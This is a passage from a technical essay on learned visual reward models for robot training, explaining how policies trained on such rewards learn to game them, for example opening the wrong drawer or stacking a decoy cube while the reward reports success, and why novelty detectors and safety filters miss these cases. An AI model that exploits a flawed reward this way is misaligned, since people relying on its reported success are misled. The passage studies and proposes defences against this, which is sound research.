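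Training can favour a collision over good behaviour even though no run can score higher than zero, the score for matching the demonstration exactly. Real robots rarely score zero, because the object starts in a slightly different place or the arm is not the one in the video. If the best good run scores −0.05, a bad run that scores −0.03 ranks above it. The limit at zero prevents this only when good behaviour scores very close to zero.

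### A spill that resembles a reflection

Suppose the robot has to carry a cup of coffee across the counter, and three features of the image matter: the cup's distance from the goal, how far it intrudes into the forbidden zone, and how much the counter shines. In the videos that the owner ranked, the shine varied with the lamp and the owner never cared about it, so training reduced its weight to zero. None of those videos showed a spill. A puddle would also make the counter shine, but with that weight at zero, the robot can't use the shine to detect one.

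The embedding is then the pair (distance, intrusion). With invented numbers, ordinary distance in place of cosine distance, and a penalty of two points for a spill, the final frames of three runs compare as follows:

| Run | Distance | Intrusion | Shine | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, stops slightly short | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
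| Fast, spills the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −2 |

The learned reward prefers the spill. Had the shine stayed in the embedding with full weight, the puddle would have cost 0.8. (Cosine distance has collisions of its own, because it ignores the length of a vector. It is zero between the embeddings (1, 2) and (5, 10).)

The encoder can still respond to things missing from the queries. Training changes each weight in a linear layer like RAPL's in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so if a feature is zero in every training image, its weights stay at their random starting values unless training also shrinks unused weights. A spill that activates such a feature would push the embedding in an arbitrary direction, most likely away from the demonstration, and the reward would fall. An open-ended score could just as easily rise. Matching therefore handles some surprises well, but it does poorly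 when the new event produces features similar to those of something the encoder was trained to ignore.

### Excessive invariance in vision networks

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed how much an image classifier can ignore in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a network that can also run in reverse and is about as accurate as a ResNet-18. They combined the part of its final state that determines the class scores for one image with the rest of the final state for another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but received exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. Gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152. They blame the standard training objective, which doesn't encourage the use of every relevant aspect of an image once a few are enough to predict the label. RAPL's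 objective has the same weakness, since a few features that order the recorded triplets correctly will make its training loss small.

Training a network to ignore some changes in its input can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to withstand small, meaningless changes became more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct answer but not the network's output.

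Newer networks have the problem too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. When the images were matched at the last layers of ten standard vision networks, people did hardly better than chance, although the networks classified these images as they did the originals. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Some changes to training made the images easier to recognise, but still much harder than natural ones.

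These blind spots differ from network to network. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise an image, other networks usually could not either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched the activations of several networks at once, which could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. A reward that required a match under several different encoders would probably be harder to satisfy with the wrong scene, though an image can be recognisable as a cup on a counter and still lack the puddle.

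Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) describe a closer parallel to reward optimization in *SPOOK*. They started with a white image and repeatedly changed one colour value of one pixel at random, keeping each change only if it raised the embedding's cosine similarity to a target, such as the phrase "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". After 50,000 attempts, about 0.3% of the values had changed, and the picture was still a white canvas with a few coloured dots. With the image–text encoder OpenCLIP, the intended target ranked first among 1,000 in 94% of cases. The dotted canvases' similarity to their targets averaged 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. With DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, the success rate was 86%.

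Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, but that limit did not help because the real photographs scored so far below it. RAPL compares frames with frames, so a run that does the task properly should score closer to the limit than a photograph compared with a caption. The more important difference is that a robot can't set individual pixels. It can only produce images of physical scenes, and nobody has shown that moving an arm could produce anything like these canvases.

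*Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether vision encoders can detect ordinary changes to a scene. Each question has four views, one of which contradicts the others because, for instance, someone has swapped two objects or removed one. For each of 17 encoders, the test picked the view whose embedding was least similar to the rest. This was right only 17–22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 5–10% of the time for swaps. People were right 97% of the time. Differences in camera angle evidently affected the embeddings more than the changes to the scene did. The task is easier for a robot with a fixed camera, and none of these encoders was tuned for it, but telling whether a robot has moved the right object depends on detecting differences like a swap.

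Information can also disappear before the encoder. Software usually shrinks an image to the size a network expects, and shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Brightness values of 90 and 110 average to 100, and so do 100 and 100. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this to construct pairs of pictures that have opposite correct answers to a question but are bit-for-bit identical after resizing. This worked for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined. They proved that the model cannot distinguish the two pictures after resizing. The pairs are artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often natural images lose a decisive detail this way.

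An ordinary camera can't capture some facts. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 85% of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it succeeded every time. A simple classifier on the ordinary camera's embedding was 87% accurate, but mostly because safe moments were common. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63%.

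### Why a novelty detector can miss the collision

One precaution is to measure how unusual each situation is and distrust the reward when it is very unusual. Many detectors that do this look only at the embedding, so they would miss the coffee spill. The spill's embedding is identical to the demonstration's, which puts it at distance zero from the data. The careful run is at distance 0.05, so such a detector would flag it before the spill.

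The coffee example is not especially unusual in this respect, because RAPL's reward already measures closeness to the demonstrations in embedding space. Training on that reward therefore selects the runs that this kind of detector scores as most familiar.

Safety filters accept or refuse a robot's planned actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state that if two states have the same embedding, every filter that reads only the embedding and the action must treat them alike. A second encoder that processes the original image can recover what the first one dropped, but not what the camera never recorded, such as the puddle when the arm blocks the camera's view of it.

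A strict filter does not solve this, because it has to refuse safe actions along with dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues group similar embeddings and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. If 40 of 100 safe actions share such a cell, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 40 to block every dangerous action in the data. In their visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the smallest overlap between safe and dangerous actions. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. However, training that encoder required examples of danger, which the data in the spill example lacked.

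In practice, approximate collisions are enough to make detectors fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distances between its features could identify pictures of dogs as new. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it had not learned to. They also trained classifiers on the features of both familiar and new images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even these classifiers could not fully separate familiar images from new ones in the harder sets.

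*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this as feature collapse and discusses a remedy, which is to constrain the encoder so that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F\big(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\big) \le K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower limit prevents different images from getting the same representation. But it conflicts with representation alignment, which is meant to give similar representations to images that differ only in irrelevant ways. Ideally, the limit would apply only to differences that matter, but specifying which differences matter is the original problem.

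A better option is to place the detector earlier in the network. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a simulated humanoid's joint positions from images, and based the reward on those positions (*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*). In one run the humanoid fell over, but the network predicted an upright body and the reward was high. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, had large errors on images of the fallen robot, and Huey and colleagues used these errors to scale the reward down. This worked even though the autoencoder also took an embedding as input. That embedding was the 2,048 numbers from the main image network, while the reward used only the 54 joint coordinates computed from them. The equivalent for RAPL would be a detector on the 512 outputs of ResNet-18 instead of the final 32. It would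 take little compute and could well detect the coffee, since the shine was still present at that stage.

### The right frames in the wrong order

Even if the encoder has no collisions, matching demonstrations can still fail because the matching rule has to express the task. Optimal transport ignores the order of frames. Huey and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the demonstration visits a series of subgoals clockwise. A run that visits them anticlockwise gets the same transport reward as a clockwise run.

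For any encoder that processes one frame at a time, shuffling the frames of a run and the rows of the transport plan in the same way leaves the total transport cost unchanged. The distance is therefore the same for both orders, so if the owner cares about order, no such encoder can agree with the owner on every triplet of videos. Complete representation alignment is then impossible, however many queries people answer.

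How much this matters depends on the task. In a simple pushing task, physics mostly enforces the order, because an object that starts far from the goal can't be at the goal first. Order is also less of a problem when the image shows what has already happened, such as a door having been opened. It is more of a problem when the robot could do the steps in either order and the individual frames would look the same.

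Two established alternatives account for the order of frames but have other flaws. Dynamic time warping allows the match to move only forward in time, but any number of the robot's frames can match one demonstration frame. In another of Huey and colleagues' examples, a robot that gets stuck at the second subgoal gets as much reward as one that completes them all. TemporalOT keeps optimal transport but matches only frames that occur at about the same time, which assumes that the robot and the demonstrator work at the same pace. If they don't, a slow run that never finishes can score higher than a successful one.

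Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA (short for "ordered coverage alignment"), estimates whether the robot has covered all the demonstration's frames in order. Let $P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda d(o_t,\tilde o_j)}$ say how well the robot's frame at time $t$ matches demonstration frame $j$, with 1 for a perfect match. The coverage of the first $j$ frames by time $t$ is

$$C_{t,j} = \max\{\,C_{t-1,j},\ \ C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\,\}.$$

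The first term keeps credit the robot has already earned. The second gives credit for frame $j$ only in proportion to the coverage of the frames before it. With $\tilde T$ frames in the demonstration, the reward at time $t$ is $C_{t,\tilde T-1}\,P_{t,\tilde T}$, so the robot gets a high reward only if it has covered all the earlier frames and is at the final frame now.

If there are three subgoals, and the match to each is 1 when the robot is there and 0.1 when it is elsewhere, ORCA gives a run that visits them in the order 1, 2, 3 rewards of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, for a total of 1.11. The order 1, 3, 2 earns 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.21. Optimal transport gives both runs zero, its best possible score. Like optimal transport, ORCA has a maximum reward, 1 per step, so it keeps the main advantage of matching.

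Huey and colleagues compared these rewards on ten simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with one demonstration video per task. The scores below are average returns as a fraction of the expert's, so they depend on how early the policy finishes the task as well as whether it does. In the mistimed demonstrations, the first fifth kept its original speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster.

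| Reward | Mistimed demonstration | Well-timed demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The large improvement from 0.11 to 0.50 applies to badly timed videos. With well-timed videos, plain optimal transport reached 0.47 and ORCA's lead was modest. The drop to 0.04 is probably due more to pace than to reversed subgoals. Speeding up the last four fifths of a video leaves the first fifth with 56–71% of the frames. Optimal transport gives every frame equal weight, so the robot scores best by spending more than half its time on the beginning of the task.

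All the Meta-World rewards in the table used an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 that had not been tuned on anyone's preferences, so the 0.04 does not measure RAPL either. Tian and colleagues had already found that transport rewards work badly with an untuned ImageNet encoder. A tuned encoder might have raised the score in every row, but it could not have fixed the problems with order and pace, which come from the matching rule.

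ORCA, in turn, depends on the encoder. The full method pretrains on TemporalOT's reward for the first half of the run, and the last row of the table shows the results without this pretraining. In one task, the robot should pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. Without pretraining, it went straight for the bottle without picking up the stick. The arm starts near the stick, and in the embedding this was close enough to holding it to earn partial credit for the grasp.

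## What happened when robot policies were trained on learned visual rewards

RAPL and ORCA both need to compare the robot with a demonstration of its task. In 2026, several groups released general reward models, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction and score how well the robot followed the instruction. One model can be used for many robots and tasks without new human rankings. Researchers have since trained policies on these scores in simulation and on physical robots.

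### Teaching a reward model to recognise failure

Large collections of robot videos consist mainly of successful demonstrations, which teach a network little about failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created artificial failures by cutting successful videos short and by changing the instructions paired with them. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a poor attempt at putting it on a shelf. They then fine-tuned an existing vision-language model on about 45,000 videos to output a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). On held-out videos, the smaller of their two models was off by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.45 when trained without the artificial failures.

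They used the larger model, RoboReward-8B, as the reward for a physical arm on two tasks that were not in its training data. Success rates over 20 trials were:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed shut. In its written description of the video, the gripper closed around the handle and pulled.

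In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained policies on reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out videos and the resulting policy's performance. So held-out accuracy is worth measuring. But the comparison covered a wide range of models, from untuned to fully trained, and a success rate doesn't show how the unsuccessful runs failed.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, also wanted to use real failed attempts, which are plentiful but rarely labeled with how far the robot got. They assembled over a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot, and used them to train a network, Robometer, with three outputs. The first is progress, for which frame $t$ of $T$ in an expert demonstration has the target $t/T$. With eight frames, the second should get 0.25 and the last 1. The second output is the probability that the robot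 has succeeded, with a target of 1 at the final frame and 0 before it. The third is a preference between two videos given the same instruction. A failed attempt can be used to train this third output without a progress label, as long as it is paired with a better video.

Some of the preference pairs combine an expert run with a failed attempt at the same task. Others combine two runs with different instructions, and the run that doesn't fit the chosen instruction also gets a progress target of zero. The rest combine a successful run with a copy that plays partly backwards, and the copy's progress targets fall again as it reverses.

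Preference comparisons and failed attempts both improved Robometer's ranking of robot runs. Liang and colleagues tested it on new scenes from three universities. They compared its final scores with the actual quality of the runs using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with preference comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well. Given two videos of different tasks, Robometer also picked the one that matched the instruction 98% of the time.

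### False successes during training

Liang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a physical arm to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. After about 40 minutes of practice, the arm's success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. The difference between the models, 17 versus 11 successes in 20 trials, is suggestive but could be luck.

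The rewards themselves differed much more clearly. During training, RoboReward gave its top score to 51 episodes, but 45 of them were failures, often ones in which the robot had handled something other than the bowl. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them real. Still, the policy trained on RoboReward nearly tripled its success rate, so a reward can help even when most of the successes it reports are false.

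Training with RoboReward did not help in a longer task, where the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave this the maximum score, which moved the episode on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack. Its success rate stayed at 20%, compared with 70% for training with Robometer.

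*From Demonstrations to Rewards* shows that a few demonstrations are sometimes enough to remove false successes from an off-the-shelf reward model. Its method, Demo2Reward, has a second model rewrite the instruction up to 100 times and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on clips cut from the demonstrations. The score weights avoiding a false success a hundred times as heavily as catching a real one. In a can-moving task, false successes fell from 26% of unfinished clips to none, though the reward model now missed 31% of real successes. This is a good trade because a missed success slows learning, while a false one gives the policy an error to exploit. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained on the true success signal. But all the unfinished clips came from demonstrations that went on to succeed, so they contain no examples of a robot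 doing the wrong thing.

### A learned score as a hint

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 24 simulated tasks with hand-written rewards. They recorded expert and random behaviour, then trained a small network on top of a frozen image encoder to rank pairs of states in the same order as the hand-written reward. They then trained policies from scratch on eight of these tasks. Most could be solved only with the hand-written or learned reward, because a success signal alone was too sparse. No policy solved the assembly task with any of the rewards.

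This is a good result for a small model, but the policy was not maximising a learned visual reward. The policies received the positions of the objects instead of images. The main reward was the simulator's true success signal, and the learned score $\Phi$ was used only for shaping. Over a long run, the shaping terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so a robot that enters an overrated state loses the gain when it leaves. Krack and colleagues warn that the usual guarantee for shaping does not apply to their model, because an image shows only part of the state. This seems too cautious, since the terms cancel for any sequence of scores, whatever those scores depend on. A bad $\Phi$ can still slow learning, but it can hardly change which behaviour is best in a long run. However, the method needs a reliable success signal, which the owner of a kitchen robot lacks.

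### Opening the wrong drawer

These studies judged their policies mainly by success rates. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues also counted the ways trained policies failed, using an evaluation set-up they call CriticHack.

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it starts partly open. If the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the run counts as a wrong-object failure. The outcome is determined from the simulator's record of the joints, which the reward models cannot access.

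The initial policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, with no learned reward involved. It succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then collected 5,040 episodes. A frozen reward model scored each episode from eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". For Robometer, the reward was the success probability at the last frame. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy, with the same algorithm and budget, on how far the middle drawer had really opened. The changes over 512 test episodes, in percentage points, were:

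| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, as its makers use it | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Success rose under every learned reward, but wrong-object failures rose at least as much. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would conclude that every reward works. The increase in wrong-object failures appeared in all five training runs with Robometer, and the gap between Robometer and the true signal was 9.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.8. Everything else was the same, so the reward must be the cause.

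The third row uses Liang and colleagues' published recipe, which adds up predicted progress and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer episodes, the success probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. The same detector had made no false alarms with the bowl, so good results on one task are poor evidence that it will work on another.

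Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true signal. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies could be as small as 4 points or as large as 25, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

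For a second initial policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training on Robometer. The extra failures came mostly from episodes in which the arm had achieved little before training. Over five training runs, 302 such episodes became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Another 45 episodes went from success to wrong-object failure and 50 went the other way, so these changes nearly cancelled out. Training mostly taught the arm to open drawers, whether or not they were the right ones.

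### Why the reward looked accurate

Robometer ordered 85% of success–failure pairs correctly overall, but only 54% of those with a wrong drawer. The overall figure is an exact weighted average. Write $A_W$ for the chance that a success outscores a wrong-object failure, $A_N$ for the chance that it outscores any other failure, and $\lambda$ for the wrong-object share of all failures. Then the overall figure is

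$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N.$$

The initial policy failed in 424 of 512 episodes, 72 of them with the wrong drawer, so $\lambda = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. With $A_W = 0.539$ and $A_N = 0.914$, the overall figure is 0.850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer run above every success, $A_W$ would be zero, but the overall figure would still be 0.76, which many people would find acceptable.

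Luo and colleagues rescored stored episodes under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and runs that had opened the top one averaged 0.60, the reverse of what the instruction calls for. RoboReward had the same fault. The scores evidently depend on the kind of task named and hardly at all on which drawer is meant.

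This is compatible with the 98% from Liang and colleagues' test, because two random videos with different instructions usually differ in far more than which of two drawers moved. A network can tell them apart without learning to locate "the middle drawer". Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### An outcome grows when it outscores what it competes with

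Under the exponential tilt, an outcome becomes more common as long as its reward exceeds the average. In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successful runs, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 across all of the initial policy's runs. Both outcomes score far above the average, so both should become more common, and the small gap between them makes little difference.

An outcome's score should be compared with the average over all runs only if that outcome can replace any other. That isn't the case in Luo and colleagues' second task, where an arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy was trained on demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. If the policy comes to favour one position, it picks the cube in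 the other less often, so stacks of the decoy replace stacks of the target, or the reverse. Stacks of the decoy should then become more common if they score higher than stacks of the target.

Luo and colleagues wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on Robometer:

| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
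|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. Robometer tends to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube is there, so moving the target there was enough to make a harmful reward useful. Task success reached 88% and 84% in the two harmless arrangements. In the harmful arrangement, training on the true signal eliminated the wrong stacks.

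The third arrangement gave the most surprising result. It included the near-red decoy that had led to wrong stacks in the first arrangement, but some training episodes had a blue decoy instead, which Robometer distinguishes well from the red target. The policy makes one choice of position for both kinds of episode, and on balance the target's position scored higher, so wrong stacks disappeared even with the near-red decoy. The reward model was the same throughout, so whether it is safe depends on which policy trains on it and in which situations.

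The comparison group matters as much as the scores. In all three arrangements, decoy stacks scored well above the average over all runs, which was between 0.30 and 0.34. Someone who applied the drawer rule would therefore have predicted an increase in every arrangement and been wrong in two of them. Luo and colleagues chose the right group because they had studied how the initial policy picks its cubes. Choosing it would take more guesswork with a less transparent policy.

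The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, reweighting the initial runs predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured increase over eight training runs was 10.2 points. The fit was closer when training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures.

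Those restricted policies were also optimized harder than the full policy. In one run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same selector succeeded 54 times when trained on the true signal. The success rate would have revealed the problem here, but it did not after the full policy's milder training.

### Checking a reward before training on it

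Because the rule depends only on the initial policy's behaviour, engineers can apply it before training. They collect one set of runs from the initial policy, sort them into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score them all with the candidate reward. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other runs, training will probably make them more common.

The test takes 120 to 512 runs, while training once takes 5,040. It was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies that trained the full policy, and they had made the prediction beforehand in seven of those studies. On a physical robot, a person can sort the runs by watching the videos. The same warning sign appeared in videos of the real arm as in the simulator, with an average of 0.59 for wrong drawers and 0.10 over all runs.

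The test has a short record of nine studies on two tasks. A more basic limitation is that it can only detect failures that someone has thought of and can recognise, and that the initial policy produces often enough to average. A failure that occurs once in a hundred runs has about a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 runs. The spinning arm that Tien and colleagues' reaching policy learned might never have appeared in such a sample.

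In CriticHack, the failure was already common before training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in one run out of seven, and training less than doubled that share. A reward can do harm by overrating a familiar failure, even if the robot never reaches a state that nobody had seen. Data that cover every situation the policy will visit are therefore not enough if the scores in those situations are wrong. The harmful training, which used Robometer, moved the policy about as far from the initial policy as training on the true signal did, with an average divergence per decision of 2.5 compared with 2.3.

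Stopping training earlier doesn't improve success without adding wrong-object failures either. With the second initial policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training. Both kept rising, and by the end the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points.

### Putting the other objects back

To fix a reward that fails the test, Luo and colleagues remove the credit a run earns for moving objects the instruction does not name. After each simulated run, they restore the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, return every unnamed object to where it started, and render the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. In a wrong-drawer run, these show an arm pulling at nothing beside a cabinet whose middle drawer is still closed.

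The repaired reward lowered the average score of wrong-drawer runs from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, but lowered that of successful runs only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost exactly as much as training on the true signal did. In the harmful stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. On the physical arm, drawer policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on plain Robometer.

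Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 runs. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than that.

The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects the instruction names. It cannot run while a robot practices in a real kitchen. It also means the reward cannot reflect side effects. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the glass upright. The repair would not help with the forbidden zone in Tian and colleagues' pushing task, because the object that enters the zone is the one the robot is supposed to move.

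When labels are available, a more general option is to train a classifier on real outcomes. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 labelled runs, including runs of policies that earlier training had changed. Training the second initial policy with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points and slightly reduced wrong-object failures.

### What carries over to an encoder tuned on rankings

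Robometer and RoboReward score a video against a sentence, and neither was tuned on one owner's triplets, so their failures are only indirect evidence about a method like RAPL. RAPL has a clear advantage in the drawer task because the demonstration shows which drawer to open, so it doesn't have to connect the word "middle" with a place in the image. If the owner ranked 60 videos from the initial policy, about eight would show the wrong drawer, which would give the encoder examples of that mistake to learn from.

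The rule about growth applies to RAPL because it holds for any score that a policy is trained to maximise under a KL penalty. A reward can therefore rank every success above every wrong-drawer run and still make wrong-drawer runs more common. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the transport reward averages −0.1 for successes, −0.3 for wrong drawers and −0.5 for runs in which the arm gets nowhere. In the proportions of Luo and colleagues' initial policy, the overall average is about −0.40. Wrong-drawer runs score above that average, so they would increase at first. Such scores are plausible because an arm that reaches the cabinet and pulls a handle looks much more like the demonstration than an arm that never arrives.

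To prevent this, the encoder has to place the wrong drawer at least as far from the demonstration as an average run. It can learn this from a ranking only if the ranking compares opening the wrong drawer with achieving nothing, and the owner considers the wrong drawer no better. Rankings of successes against wrong drawers don't provide that comparison, however many the owner answers. The rank correlations that Tian and colleagues report don't show whether the encoder meets this requirement, because they combine all kinds of failure in one number. Scoring a few hundred of the initial policy's runs with the tuned encoder and averaging the scores by type of failure would show whether it does.

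## A guarantee for policies that stay near the data

If the robot and its owner both score a few hundred runs of the initial policy, the results can show which failures the learned reward scores too highly and how strongly that reward correlates with the true one in the situations the policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this correlation limits how much true reward a newly trained policy can lose, as long as the new policy doesn't move too far from the old one.

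### Correlation on the initial policy's states

Write $R$ for the learned reward, $R^*$ for the true one and $\pi_0$ for the initial policy, so that $r$ is free to stand for a correlation. As before, $J(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ are a policy's average learned and true rewards. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the states and actions that the initial policy visits. The correlation is then

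$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_0}}\left[\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{R^*(s,a)-J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*}\right].$$

Laidlaw and colleagues call the learned reward an $r$-correlated proxy if this number is above zero. A large error in a single state can violate a uniform bound on the error, but it hardly affects the correlation if the initial policy rarely visits that state. In states that policy never visits, the two rewards can differ by any amount. This permissive definition fits rewards that people actually choose, such as average speed in the traffic simulator.

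Their standard for success is also modest. They count a policy as reward hacking if it optimizes the learned reward but ends up with less true reward than the initial policy. A robot that improves only slightly meets this standard, even if it could have done far better.

### The bound

Suppose the trained policy $\pi$ visits only states and actions to which the initial policy gives some probability. Then

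$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. On the right, the gain in learned reward comes first, also in standard deviations, and then a deduction for how far the policy has moved. The distance is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

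$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\rho_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

This divergence grows very quickly when a policy starts to spend much of its time in situations that used to be rare. If a situation goes from 1% of the occupancy to 50%, the divergence is about 24. If it goes from one in a million to 50%, the divergence is about 250,000. The KL divergence for the same two changes is only 1.6 and 6.2.

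To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the initial policy, giving $Z$ and $Z^*$. The difference $Z - rZ^*$ then has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r\cdot r = 1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So the average of $Z - rZ^*$ under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The averages of $Z$ and $Z^*$ under the new policy are the two gains, and rearranging gives the bound. The argument works for any two distributions, so it also covers a reward like RAPL's, which depends on the whole run, if we use distributions over runs.

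If the learned reward improves by one standard deviation, the right side is positive only while the divergence is below $1/(1-r^2)$. That limit is about 1.6 for $r=0.6$, 5.3 for $r=0.9$ and 50 for $r=0.99$. The same inequality shows that a gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 1, so at $r=0.6$ there is very little room. The guaranteed change in true reward for such a gain, in standard deviations, is:

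| Correlation | Divergence 1 | Divergence 3 | Divergence 10 | Divergence 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.33 | −0.64 | −2.55 | −7.76 |
| 0.9 | +0.63 | +0.27 | −0.42 | −2.31 |
| 0.99 | +0.87 | +0.76 | +0.56 | 0.00 |

A negative entry means only that the theorem doesn't rule out a fall of that size in the true reward. The limit grows with the square of the gain, so a gain of two standard deviations allows a divergence of about 21 at $r=0.9$.

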